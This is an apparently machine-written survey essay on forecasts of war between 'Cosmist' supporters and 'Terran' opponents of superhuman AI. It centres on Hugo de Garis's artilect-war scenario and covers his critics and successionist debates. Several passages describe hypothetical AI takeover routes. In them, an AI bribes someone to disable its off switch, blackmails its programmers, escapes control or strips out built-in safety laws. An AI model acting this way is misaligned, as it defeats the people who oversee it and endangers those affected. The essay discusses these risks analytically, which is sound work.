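# Forecasts of political conflict between supporters and opponents of superhuman AI

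## What was predicted and by whom

Since 1989, a few writers have predicted that humanity will divide over whether to build machines far more intelligent than people. The best known, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, expects a war between supporters and opponents of such machines to kill billions of people in the second half of this century. Other writers expect the machines to arrive peacefully, or expect people to fight over something else, such as jobs or the power AI systems hold.

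### Hugo de Garis

De Garis, an Australian, took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) recounts that he left for England in his early twenties, tutored mathematics at Cambridge, worked for years in the computer industry in Brussels, and decided at 40 to take a doctorate in AI there. He used a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, copies the best with small random changes and repeats. With it he tuned a network of 16 artificial neurons until it could make a set of simulated stick legs walk. He used the term "artificial brain" for a very large collection of such networks, some producing movements, others detecting signals, and others selecting which movement to switch on.

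He pursued that idea in Japan from 1992, then in Brussels again, at Utah State University and finally in China, and retired in 2010. Around 1993 he announced that he would build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. In 2001 he put the figure at nearly 100 million, about a tenth of his target, even though he was designing the machine himself. That miss is a reason to treat his dates with caution, but it has little bearing on his political argument. The AI systems that people now argue about come from a different approach, which trains very large networks on text and other data.

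In 2001 de Garis said that he privately supported building godlike machines but publicly opposed it. He thought it would be a "cosmic tragedy" never to build them, but he was horrified by the thought that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath". *Gigadeath* is his word for a war that kills billions of people.

### The forecast and its dates

De Garis has been making this forecast for so long that its dates have changed. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, an article in the June 1989 issue of *AI Magazine*, he wrote that within two human generations researchers would learn to use enormous computing power in brainlike ways. He predicted that world politics would then probably center on which species should dominate the planet, a question he later called *species dominance*. He asked for a world conference on the subject.

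In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), a paper for a philosophy journal, Hugo de Garis called supporters of building superhuman AI "Cosmists" and opponents "Terras", and predicted a conflict between them on a "planetary and military scale". Writing in May 1989, he expected that in 20 to 50 years, between about 2009 and 2039, humanity would have to decide whether to build it.

In his 2001 online book, de Garis called a major war almost certain and put it in the second half of the century. A printed edition came out in 2005 and a Chinese version in 2007, according to the biography that accompanies an interview, *Hugo de Garis*. *The Artilect War* (2008), a conference paper with the same title as the book, puts the war "late in the 21st century". It appeared in March 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the range of a human mind. De Garis was then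 running the China-Brain Project at Xiamen University, a four-year, 3-million-yuan attempt to build a brain out of 15,000 evolved networks. The dates in his earliest forecasts are the closest to the present.

### The camps

An *artilect*, short for "artificial intellect", is a machine of godlike intelligence. World Wide Words, a site about English usage, credits de Garis with coining the term. In 2001 he used it to mean a machine trillions of trillions of times above the human level. In 1990 he had excluded from the definition any machine that people could keep obedient, because an artilect redesigns itself by trial and error and nobody can be sure what its goals will be afterwards. No existing AI system is an artilect in either sense. Most of the current argument is about a less extreme possibility, *superhuman AI* or *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at virtually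 every mental task.

A *Cosmist* favours building artilects even at the risk of human extinction. De Garis held that anyone who decides to build them accepts that risk, because nobody can rule it out. He would apply the label to people who want superhuman AI and believe engineers can make it safe, but they would reject it, so the number of Cosmists depends greatly on whose description one uses.

A *Terran* (the "Terra" of 1990) opposes building artilects because they might destroy humanity. Terrans can be content with household robots, since they want to limit how intelligent machines become. De Garis's glossary adds that Terrans would stop the Cosmists by any means, including war, which makes his forecast part of the definition. The term is more useful without that addition, because whether opponents of superhuman AI would fight is the question being investigated.

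A *Cyborg* wants to become an artilect by adding components to the brain. In the 2001 book, de Garis treated Cyborgs either as a third category or as a subgroup of the Cosmists; by 2008 he listed them as one of three major camps. He doubted that they could keep the peace between the other two. By his figures, engineered matter the size of a grain of sugar could outthink the brain around it by a factor of trillions, so a Terran would see a Cyborg as an artilect in human disguise.

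Current debate has added the term *successionist* for someone who thinks it acceptable or good that AI should replace humanity. The essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes successionist ideologies as presenting replacement as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable. A person who thinks replacement is inevitable but hates the prospect is not a successionist.

Successionists also differ from Cyborgs, as the writer Émile Torres (2026) stresses in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. Successionists would let newly made machines displace people. Others in Silicon Valley want people to merge with machines or move their minds into computers, and many of them strongly object to successionism. Torres, a hostile critic of both groups, thinks the difference would matter little to ordinary humans, because enhanced beings would have no reason to keep them around. This argument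 is about where merging would lead, and it does not show that those who want to merge also want everyone else gone.

The newest label, *handoverism*, concerns control rather than survival. Williams (2026) defines it in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, rejected the idea in late November 2026. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that most AI companies know how unwelcome a handover would be but have no better plan for superintelligence, other than not building it.

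Some of the people building AI do not hold Cosmist beliefs but are resigned to superintelligence. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who told Teslo that rule by a hopefully kind AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that there was no longer any way to stop superintelligence.

### Speed, superhuman AI and replacement

An *accelerationist* wants AI developed as fast as possible, usually because they expect humans to benefit. Many people want only one of fast development, superhuman AI, and the replacement of humanity, though it is easy to move from wanting the first to wanting the second, and then the third.

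The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants AI to be developed quickly. He expects it to bring people a golden age of abundance and worries that regulation will stifle it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) mentions him alongside successionists because he listed thinkers from effective accelerationism among his "patron saints". The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded that movement in 2022, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning flesh and blood. Andreessen's admiration for the movement is still weak evidence that he would welcome the end of humanity.

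The essayist Scott Alexander wants superhuman AI but is willing to wait for it. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Torres (2026) quotes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, he argued for giving scientists the time and resources to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims match human ones. He also rejected a permanent ban, which he said would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". His position falls between those of the accelerationists, who would find him too slow, and the Terrans, who would find him reckless.

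Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, accepts the replacement of humans by AI. In September 2025 he held a symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond people that they would want it to take their place. He argues that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humans may not be its best carriers. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that human extinction would be acceptable, because AI systems learn from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who spoke at the event, disagreed and told the audience that he wanted AI to be "just a tool".

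Faggella's view does not require haste either. *why i am not a successionist* complains that many people working to prevent AI disasters would choose a sufficiently well-aligned AI successor over a slower future for human descendants. This is one person's impression, not a survey result. If it is even partly right, some of the people most worried about reckless AI development are closer to the successionists than to the Terrans on the question de Garis thought decisive.

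### Opinion, camp, party and armed side

De Garis expected the disagreement to move from talk to political parties, then to assassination and sabotage, and finally to war. Each step is a separate prediction that has to be supported by its own evidence.

Hugo de Garis used to end his lectures by asking the audience to vote on whether to build artilects despite the risk, and he reports splits between 60/40 and 40/60. These votes measure the opinions of people who attended his lectures, but not whether they would join any group, let alone fight.

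An *organised camp* has members, money and spokespeople. A small camp of this kind organised Faggella's symposium. A *political party*, either new or an existing one that adopts the cause, takes the dispute to voters. Most disputes over technology never reach this stage, because voters on both sides care more about other issues.

An *armed side* has weapons and fighters under a common command, and usually has a government's support or controls territory. People who burn down laboratories, each acting alone, are not an armed side. Such attacks are *anti-technology extremism*, the use or advocacy of violence to stop a technology or a technological society. This term does not cover lawful opposition, however fierce.

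De Garis's comparison shows why predictions of political division should be separated from predictions of war. He likened the dispute he predicted to the one over who should own capital, which shaped the politics of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In Russia that dispute escalated from pamphlets to civil war. In Sweden it produced trade unions and a governing party, but no civil war. A prediction in 1880 that Europeans would divide bitterly over property would have been right about both countries, but a prediction of war over it only about Russia.

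### AI in December 2026

De Garis did not expect machines to show the first interesting signs of intelligence before about 2030. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI still fails at ordinary paid work more often than not. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported that its newest public model matched or beat a human professional on 41.3 per cent of a set of real freelance projects. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Teslo found people in San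 Francisco discussing self-improving AI as something perhaps a few months away.

De Garis's forecast about the late twenty-first century can now be tested several decades early. The speed of progress could also weaken his case, because he wrote that if machines went from first signs of intelligence to runaway growth in less than about five years, the argument among humans would not have time to become a war.

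### Where the forecasters part

Some forecasters expect a peaceful transition instead of the war between camps that de Garis predicts. At a conference in 2009, de Garis debated J. Storrs Hall, then president of the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank. According to IEET's *Debate on AGI* (2009), Hall argued that rising machine intelligence would create a utopia. Others make the more modest prediction that people will adapt, or that ordinary politics will contain the dispute.

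Most later writers expect conflict, but over other issues. Some think people will divide over whether AI systems should hold power or have rights, while others think they will divide over who loses work, land or influence as AI spreads. Torres asks whether the transition from human to AI rule could itself lead to war, and adds that they limit their own opposition to debate and persuasion.

How opinion divides matters to all of these forecasts. An even split, like the one among de Garis's lecture audiences, would give both sides enough people for a long struggle. In a lopsided split, a small group with laboratories and money would face nearly everyone else and would need a state's protection to hold out.

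The forecasters also disagree about who will organise. De Garis expected new parties to form over whether humans should remain the dominant species, while those who foresee a quarrel over jobs or land would expect unions, local campaigns and existing parties to take the lead. It is also unclear whether attacks will stay rare and scattered or become more common and attract support. Even a steady rise would not settle whether there will be a war that kills billions, because a few people can carry out an arson attack, but such a war would need governments or armies on both sides.

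## De Garis's forecast of a war between Cosmists and Terrans

De Garis expected the quarrel over artilects to produce armies because he thought neither side could safely let the other have its way. He did not write the argument as a numbered list, but his 2001 book and 2008 paper supply these seven premises:

1. Technology will make artilects possible in this century.
2. Nobody can be sure that artilects would spare humanity.
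3. People must therefore either build them and accept some risk of extinction, or not build them at all.
4. Many people will want to build them, and many will not.
5. Each side will see the other as monstrous.
6. Opponents have to act before artilects exist, because afterwards they would lose.
7. Both sides will have the weapons of the late twenty-first century.

He added that the war would kill billions, a figure he reached by extending the rising death tolls of major wars since Napoleon.

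De Garis called his forecast almost certain, but it depends on seven premises. If the premises were independent and each were 80 per cent likely, all seven would hold only about 21 per cent of the time. For all seven to be 95 per cent likely to hold, each would have to be more than 99 per cent likely. The premises are not independent, since people who think their opponents are monsters are also more likely to arm themselves. All seven are therefore more likely to hold than this calculation suggests, but near certainty still requires strong support for each one.

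### Why artilects would be possible but unpredictable

De Garis argued that artilects are possible by comparing the brain's processing rate with that of future computers. He took the human brain to have about 100 billion neurons, each with ten thousand connections that signal at most ten times a second, for a maximum of 10¹⁶ signals a second. He then extrapolated Moore's law, the trend for the number of components on a chip to double every year or two, and expected a single atom to store one bit of information by about 2020. A handheld object has about a trillion trillion atoms. If each could switch in a quadrillionth of a second, the object would process roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times the brain's rate.

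No computer on sale in 2026 stores data on single atoms. De Garis conceded that speed is not intelligence, and that engineers would first have to learn how the brain uses its circuits. He was confident that they would, because nature already assembles intelligent beings out of molecules, which shows it is possible. The political argument requires much less than a factor of a trillion trillion, since a machine only somewhat more intelligent than the people in charge of it would be enough to make them wonder how long they could control it.

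De Garis's doubts about controlling such machines came from his own laboratory work. He evolved his circuits with a genetic algorithm and usually did not try to find out how the winning designs worked. He might have explained one circuit with much tedious effort, but the explanation would not have helped him design the next. The builder of an artificial brain would know how it had behaved so far but would have to guess how it would behave after further changes.

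De Garis considered and rejected the obvious remedies. Factory tests might themselves be dangerous, since a machine of human ability could become far more intelligent during the test. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, would not survive random changes to the circuits, and a clever enough machine could remove them. An off switch would work on an isolated machine but not on a network that the world economy depended on. A machine that knew about the switch might also bribe someone to disable it, perhaps with a cure for cancer.

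His worry also applies to today's AI systems. Training adjusts a network until it scores well, but the builders cannot fully explain how the network does so.

The claim that uncertainty leaves only a yes-or-no choice is harder to accept. De Garis never estimated the risk of extinction and allowed that it might be remote. His Terrans refuse any risk above zero, and the only way to eliminate the risk is never to build artilects. People do not usually treat even terrible risks this way. Most governments that fear a rival's nuclear weapons have tolerated them, though a few have bombed reactors. De Garis also admitted that most people have some sympathy with both sides, and the ban he predicted would only cap machines at a safe level of intelligence. People can bargain over where to set a cap, as they do with speed limits, without dividing into two camps.

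### The Cosmist case

The reason that moved de Garis most was what he called the "big picture". The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in its galaxy, which is one of billions, and a person lives for about 80 years in a universe billions of years old. To a Cosmist, the survival of one species on one planet matters little on that scale. An artilect might live for ever, cross space and understand things that no human brain could.

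De Garis used a story about bacteria to explain what humanity would lose by refusing to build artilects. An alien visits Earth three billion years ago, when all life is single-celled, and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. This is good for the bacteria, because larger creatures would have eaten them in enormous numbers, but it also means that there will never be plants, animals, people or Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. De Garis expected his readers to find this tragic, and then to see that humans who ban artilects are doing what the alien did. But the story assumes that artilects would make something as valuable as Beethoven's Ninth, and he admitted that people would be too stupid to recognise it if they did.

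In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), de Garis argued that one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, so never building one would be a greater tragedy than the end of humanity. He held this view even though he called it monstrous in human terms.

The second Cosmist motive is religious. De Garis regarded the traditional religions as superstition, but he felt the craving behind them, more so as he grew older and his friends and his second wife died. Cosmism gave him awe and a purpose without requiring him to believe anything that science contradicts. It also offered him a way to leave something behind, and he compared an artilect to a pharaoh's pyramid. He expected the new religion to produce fanatics, as older ones had. The religious motive explains better than the astronomical one why Cosmists might fight, because people who want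 AI for housework can accept limits on its intelligence, while believers who have been promised a god cannot.

He also thought that people are born to explore and would build artilects for the same reason Edmund Hillary climbed Everest. He predicted that once the whole world was rich, a "global ennui" would set in and people would want something difficult to do.

Two other items on his list of Cosmist arguments, money and military rivalry, are forces that would help Cosmists even if nobody agreed with them. He expected almost every institution to want its computers to be just a little smarter, a process he called "creeping cosmism", and millions of jobs to come to depend on it. Company heads would make their products "warm and fuzzy" and avoid talking about godlike machines, for fear of frightening their customers. Rival defence ministries (he had the United States and China in mind) would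 protect their AI laboratories even if most of the public wanted them closed. De Garis imagined that these laboratories might prefer to hire Cosmists.

These forces explain how artilect research could continue while Cosmism remained unpopular. They also mean that many people on the Cosmist side would be there for a salary or out of patriotism, and they probably would not go to war for artilects.

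### The Terran case

De Garis presented the Terran position as self-defence. A jury will forgive someone who shoots a burglar to stop him killing the family, and Terrans would apply the same reasoning to defending the human species. They would be horrified to hear Cosmists discuss what chance of human extinction is "acceptable", particularly since nobody knows how to calculate it.

The Terrans' angriest charge is that Cosmists would risk the lives of billions of people who had never agreed to it, whereas Hillary risked his own life on Everest. Moving the work into space would not answer this charge, because the artilects could come back. De Garis's Terrans would therefore forbid the experiments anywhere, spy on distant colonies and destroy any colony that declared independence. On this argument, the Terrans could not let the Cosmists live apart from them, which is how hostile groups often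 keep the peace.

De Garis thought the Terrans would also have a less rational motive, because evolution had left people with a fear of anything suddenly unfamiliar, and intelligent robots and Cyborgs would set it off. Terrans would say that the fear counts even if it is unfounded, because several billion frightened people are worse off than they were before. Safety tests might reassure people who worry about extinction, but would do little for those who cannot bear to have an intelligent robot in the house.

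De Garis tried to be fair to both camps but did not claim to be neutral. He admitted choosing the names to flatter the Cosmists. "Cosmist" suggests someone looking out at the cosmos, and "Terran" someone looking down at the earth.

### Why they would kill each other

In terms de Garis coined, Terrans call Cosmists "speciecidal monsters", worse than Hitler or Stalin because they could kill everyone. Cosmists call Terrans "deicidal monsters" because they would prevent the birth of gods. The Terrans' accusation will probably arouse more passion, because they fear for their own grandchildren, whereas the Cosmists would be grieving for beings that do not exist yet.

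The timing of the war depends on what de Garis called the "first strike" window. Once artilects exist, he thought, Terrans would have no chance against them. Cosmists are only human, so Terrans who attack early enough have at least an even chance. They would also think killing Cosmists justified. A Terran who believes there is a one per cent chance that artilects will kill eight billion people would calculate 80 million expected deaths, far more than the few million Cosmists whom de Garis's Terrans are willing to kill.

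Cosmists can make the same calculation. They would expect an attack and arm themselves, and Terrans would take their weapons as a reason to attack sooner. A war against well-armed Cosmists might then kill billions, which would change the calculation. De Garis saw the irony that humanity might nearly destroy itself to avoid being destroyed, but he answered that people would have a better chance of surviving a war among themselves than one against artilects.

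### From household robots to an asteroid

In the sequence of events forecast in de Garis's 2001 book, researchers know what is coming a decade or more before the public does. They warn people, who lose interest because they see nothing alarming in the shops.

People then buy household robots that clean, teach their children and keep them company. Every few years they replace these robots with better ones. At first they laugh at a robot that talks like a small child, but a few models later the robots talk well, and people begin to ask how smart the manufacturers will let the machines get.

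Clergy discuss the question in sermons, and speakers raise it at local political meetings. National politicians take it up once they see that it is popular. For a while very little happens, because the machines are useful and have not hurt anyone, and people get used to them.

As the machines approach human ability, governments set up advisory boards, which repeat in more cautious language what the researchers said years earlier. Terran vigilante groups form, and some Terrans begin to sabotage AI companies. The companies tighten security and give their leading researchers bodyguards. Assassins kill some company heads. Some people had already told de Garis that he deserved to be killed if he went on with his work, and he replied that they were among the first Terrans.

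De Garis expected the public to turn against the machines only after the machines harmed someone, in an accident or an attack. He suggested that a household robot might poison its owners' drinks, that soldier robots might get out of control, or that a network of machines might blackmail its programmers. He thought the first such disaster would probably not happen in a home, because companies would test household robots thoroughly and make them physically weak.

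In de Garis's scenario, the public demands a ban after one or more disasters, and the United Nations attempts one, but some countries hold out. Japan, in his example, might depend so heavily on AI exports that it could not afford to stop while Korea or China carried on. Other countries might respond with an embargo. After further disasters, the holdouts are won over too, until probably every government on Earth has Terran policies. If one person could build an artilect in a basement, democracies would have to spy on people's homes to enforce these policies, and universities would dismiss Cosmists in what he called a witch-hunt.

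De Garis warned readers that the rest of his scenario was speculation. The defeated Cosmists form a secret society and send a few hundred people to an asteroid, where they pose as a mining company or a religious order. They choose members with extreme care, perhaps slipping them truth drugs to test their loyalty. On the asteroid they build artilects and a weapon small enough to hide, such as a swarm of microscopic robots that could eat every plant on Earth. When the Terrans find out and threaten to destroy the colony, the colonists reveal their weapon. The two sides enter a stand-off like the Cold War, which then breaks down.

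De Garis predicts that billions of people on Earth will die if the Cosmists win. If the Terrans win, he expects a new generation of Cosmists to try again a few decades later, and the cycle to repeat until the Cosmists succeed.

The events up to the sabotage are easy to imagine, because campaigns against other technologies have gone through many of them. The ban and the asteroid war are harder to believe. Every government would have to agree to the ban, and in the war a few hundred people would have to be a match for the whole Earth. De Garis himself gave a good reason to doubt that they could be. When he considered whether Cosmists might simply flee into deep space, he concluded that the billions of people on Earth would invent faster missiles and catch them. Yet he also wrote that the scenario in which the Cosmists escape, the artilects leave the solar system and humanity survives "might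 just be the one that happens in reality".

De Garis considered eight ways of avoiding the war and found none likely enough. He objected to several because he thought Terrans would not tolerate the risk, which assumes that they would have the power to act on their fears. He also insisted that the details did not matter because most routes would end in gigadeath, but he worked out only the asteroid route at any length.

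### The 2008 version

By 2008, de Garis had described a second way the war could start. In the conference paper's scenario, household machines again improve every year, and the argument spreads from technologists to the public. Political parties then form along Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg lines. As alarm turns to panic, people assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn robot factories. The Terrans seize a world government, which he thought would probably exist by the middle of the century, and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists strike back at once because they have been reading Terran arguments and have their own forces ready.

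The two versions match up to the assassinations, but after that they share little except the war. The paper does not include the disaster that turns public opinion, the United Nations ban or the asteroid.

De Garis's 2001 and 2008 forecasts also differ on public opinion. In 2001 he knew that his lecture audiences split about evenly, but he guessed that "when push really comes to shove" fear would lead most people to side with the Terrans. In that version, the Terrans win a ban through political pressure, and the Cosmists leave Earth because they have lost the argument. In 2008 he left out the Terran majority and gave the even split as a reason to expect a more bitter war. That may be why the Terrans need a coup in the later version, since a party with half the votes cannot count on winning an election.

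De Garis also changed the role of world government in his forecast. In the glossary of his 2001 book, he looked forward to a global state, which he named Globa, that would end major wars. In the later version, the Terrans capture such a state and use it to start a major war.

The 2008 war is closer to de Garis's long-standing description of the conflict as a planet-wide civil war, with supporters of each side living in the same countries. In the 2001 story, nearly all the Cosmists who fight are on one asteroid. That story also depends on a large, lasting majority against artilects, which would make the 2008 story less likely.

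De Garis was less careful in 2008 about stating how confident he was. He wrote in one place that the dispute "may" lead to a war that kills billions and in another that the war "will" kill billions. The paper has no warning about speculation like the one in the book, even though the later steps of his forecast had changed almost completely in the seven years between them.

### Which side de Garis was on

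For about ten years, de Garis presented both the Cosmist and Terran cases without choosing a side. In his 2001 essay, he described his own position as "I'm both". After friends called him a hypocrite for asking everyone else to choose, he settled on being a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private.

He seems to have meant this. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he wrote that living with the consequences had taught him something of what genocide means. He had a recurring nightmare in which artilects killed his descendants. He asked himself whether he would continue his work if he were certain it would cause billions of deaths. As a Cosmist he answered yes, but he also found the idea repulsive, and he concluded that he would have to live with the dilemma.

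De Garis had a practical case for continuing his work. He thought that machines with human-level ability were decades away, and that until then artificial brains would take over boring and dangerous work. In the meantime he could warn people, so that they could stop the Cosmists if they wanted to. He pointed out that a complete Cosmist would not have warned them.

One internet newsletter called de Garis a "technoquack" and said he was looking for a Hollywood agent. He was a founding member of a small film company, Artilect Productions, and wanted to make a film that would terrify its audience. In the 1980s he had campaigned in the European media for what he called men's liberation, and he wrote that this had taught him he could push a new ideology. He also said he had painted the two camps in black and white "for dramatic effect". All this is reason to suspect that the real camps would be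 less distinct than his, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

De Garis also worried about being too persuasive. He thought of Rousseau and Marx, whose ideas had led to wars, and felt a shiver as he wrote down the Cosmist arguments because he feared a future movement might use them.

### Geraci's criticism

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, thinks books like de Garis's are religious apocalypse in scientific language. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found that popular books about robotics and AI share three features with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of living there in purified bodies.

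The main examples in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) are the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expect people to copy their minds into machines and live forever. Geraci lists the printed edition of *The Artilect War* as a supporting text. He cites de Garis for the need for a new religion, for despair at how little a human brain can do in one lifetime, and for the belief that the rise of superhuman machines is inevitable and good.

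De Garis could have agreed with much of this, since he called Cosmism a religion himself, and Geraci credits such authors with being honest about it. But de Garis fits the pattern less well than Kurzweil does. He considered becoming an artilect but decided that the added machinery would overwhelm his old self, so he might as well build one from scratch and think of it as his child. He promises his Cosmist followers no heaven, and they may well be killed. The Terrans hardly fit the pattern, because they want the world to stay as it is. De Garis also gave both sides good arguments and partly belonged to each, whereas in the ancient texts God defeats the forces of evil.

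Geraci's reading helps explain why de Garis wrote of artilects as destiny and even suggested that the laws of physics might make them inevitable. Such claims need evidence. The criticism also supports the forecast in one respect. If the hope of building artilects affects people as a religion does, some may make sacrifices for it that they would not make for a commercial product.

Geraci's analysis does not show that the forecast is false. People can have religious reasons for believing something true, and Geraci holds that these promises matter to public debate whether or not they are plausible. He also says little about the political half of de Garis's argument, in which frightened people form parties, sabotage companies and strike first.

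In a blog post, *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci also objected that enthusiasts do not properly explain how software that answers email or steers a robot will lead to godlike machines. AI in 2026 does much more than answer email, though it is still far from godlike. He added that prophetic books have seldom brought about the apocalypse they describe.

Geraci's comparison with Japan challenges the forecast more directly. De Garis thought that fear of intelligent machines was part of human nature and that the two camps would probably not divide along national borders. Geraci argues that religious traditions affect how people receive robots. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought the machines flowers. If attitudes differ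 that much between countries, Cosmists and Terrans might be concentrated in different places, and their dispute would resemble an ordinary conflict between governments more than a global civil war.

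## The view that superhuman AI will arrive without such a war

Many people take superhuman AI as seriously as de Garis does but expect no war over it. Some think people will merge with the machines, leaving nobody to fight them. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and friendly opponent of de Garis, thinks superintelligence will arrive peacefully and benefit people. Others suggest that the machines will move into space, or that they will improve too quickly for anyone to raise an army. De Garis answered all of these arguments in his 2001 book, in several cases because readers had emailed them to him.

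### Merging with machines

Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines instead of competing with them. If people gradually add machine parts to their brains, the first beings with the powers of an artilect will be former humans, and Cosmists and Terrans would have nothing left to fight about. De Garis ended his 2008 paper by recommending a BBC programme, *Human V2.0*, in which Kurzweil was the optimist and de Garis the pessimist.

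Someone who had heard de Garis lecture at the University of Melbourne wrote to him that society might slowly accept artilects as "one of us", and that people might find that having a human body was never very important to being human. De Garis replied that he was sorry, but he foresaw only distrust, hatred and eventually war.

He thought the merger argument naive because it would work only if everyone upgraded at the same rate. Rich countries could afford the technology sooner than poor ones, and he expected millions of people, perhaps billions, to refuse it.

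To show why they would refuse, he described a young mother who enhances her newborn baby by adding a piece of artilect material the size of a grain of sugar to its brain. The baby looks the same, but it now spends about a trillionth of its mental capacity on human thoughts and the rest on thoughts its mother could never follow. De Garis concluded that she has in effect killed her child. He expected most mothers to find the idea repellent, and Terrans to hate Cyborgs as much as they hated artilects.

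He also thought Cyborgs would make a war more likely. Terrans would become more paranoid because they could not tell a Cyborg from an ordinary person at a distance. In the 2008 version of his forecast, the growing number of Cyborgs in daily life hastens the Terrans' first strike. Some Cosmists might change sides after seeing how Cyborgs behaved.

The story of the baby is powerful because the change happens in one step. With a much weaker implant, the human and machine parts of the brain might contribute about equally, and de Garis agreed with one reader that such a Cyborg would be different from an artilect. His own predictions about genetic engineering also suggest more gradual change. He expected parents to start by removing genes for disease and then to choose children who were a little taller or cleverer, while society grew used to a wider range of people. He thought parents would eventually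 stop, since they could barely hold a conversation with a child whose IQ was more than 100 points above theirs. But brain implants could raise intelligence considerably before the gap became that large.

De Garis also set too strict a condition for avoiding war when he said that everyone must upgrade together. The people who refuse need only be willing to live beside those who accept, as the Amish live peacefully among neighbours who drive cars. The comparison is limited, because opponents of superhuman AI fear that it might one day exterminate them, and the Amish have no such fear of cars.

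He was less certain about this than the word "naive" suggests. When he listed ways of avoiding a catastrophe, he called universal merger "harder to judge", because people would see their friends upgrade and benefit. He also thought many people would copy their brains into computers in the hope of living forever. Terrans, he thought, might find these copies less alien than pure artilects as long as the human part dominated.

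A bigger difficulty for Kurzweil's side is timing, because merger can prevent a conflict over superhuman AI only if the brain upgrades are ready at about the same time as the AI. If the AI arrives within a few years, as some forecasters now expect, people will have to decide what to do about it before the upgrades are available.

### Goertzel's peaceful rise

Goertzel has helped organise research on artificial general intelligence since the 2000s through books, workshops and conferences. He and de Garis have similar goals. De Garis once told an interviewer that they disagreed only about the politics, because Goertzel thought artilects could arrive peacefully.

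In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), Goertzel predicts that humans will merge with technology, so he accepts part of Kurzweil's argument too. His Cosmism has little in common with the fierce religion de Garis expected. He writes that more advanced beings would quite possibly find Cosmism about as silly as every other human philosophy, and that he doubts he would mourn it. People seem unlikely to kill for a belief held so lightly, but de Garis never claimed that all Cosmists would be fanatics, and he thought a few hundred determined ones would be enough to build artilects.

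Goertzel has not become more cautious as AI has improved. Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* presents him as an optimist about superintelligence who wants many independent builders to develop it faster. If Goertzel is right that the results will be good, ordinary people will have less and less reason to become Terrans. But spreading the work so widely would make a ban harder to enforce.

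The two men debated the subject again in 2026 for Future Day, an annual event. The moderator, Adam Ford, asked whether an artilect war was inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species. According to the outline in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds*, de Garis spoke first, Goertzel answered, and they then argued directly. Ford also asked what would motivate an AI to behave morally. De Garis discussed what happens once AI becomes extremely powerful, and Goertzel discussed at length whether a superintelligence would be indifferent or compassionate.

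De Garis has long feared that artilects would be indifferent to people, and in his book he compared the way they might treat people to the way people swat mosquitoes. But even if Goertzel is right about their compassion, the war could still happen, because De Garis's Terrans attack before artilects exist, when nobody can know how kind they will be. To prevent that attack, Goertzel would have to persuade the Terrans that artilects will be compassionate.

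A reader told de Garis that humans evolved past apes without wanting to exterminate them. De Garis replied that people butcher cows and pigs because they like the taste, and that the reader was relying on trust when the real issue was risk. He said that responsible leaders would hope for the best and plan for the worst, and that the reader "would never be a general or a political leader".

He still held most of these views in 2026. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* summarises a 90-minute interview in which he again warned of an artilect war and was still torn between admiring and fearing artilects. Current AI systems had impressed him so much that he treated them almost as intellectual companions. But he doubted that people could guarantee lasting control over machines that keep improving themselves.

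The futurist Giulio Prisco expects peace for a different reason. Abbott (2012), in *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, quotes his view that education and civilisation are gradually making the human race "gentler and more compassionate", so Cosmists will not start a war. But de Garis expected the Terrans to strike first. They might be gentle people too, but they would believe they were defending their families. Abbott, who criticises Prisco's faith in progress, found Prisco's grand dreams terrifying as well as fascinating, so promises of a wonderful future can evidently alarm some of the people they are meant to reassure.

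De Garis agreed with the optimists that the benefits would prevent conflict for a while, but only until the first disaster. He expected one because of Murphy's law, reasoning that once machines are smart enough to do something really wrong, sooner or later they will. The benefits can prevent a conflict only if no such disaster happens or the public forgives it. People have forgiven disasters involving some technologies but not others. They kept flying after terrible air crashes, but Italians voted against nuclear power the year after the Chernobyl accident.

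### Machines that leave for space

The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that intelligent machines and people could live apart, with the machines in space. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, the programmer Hal Finney (1997) compared this idea with de Garis's after reading a *Wired* interview with de Garis. According to Finney, Moravec expected only "temporary stability", in which the machines would leave Earth alone while their skills matured. After that, distance alone would not protect people on Earth.

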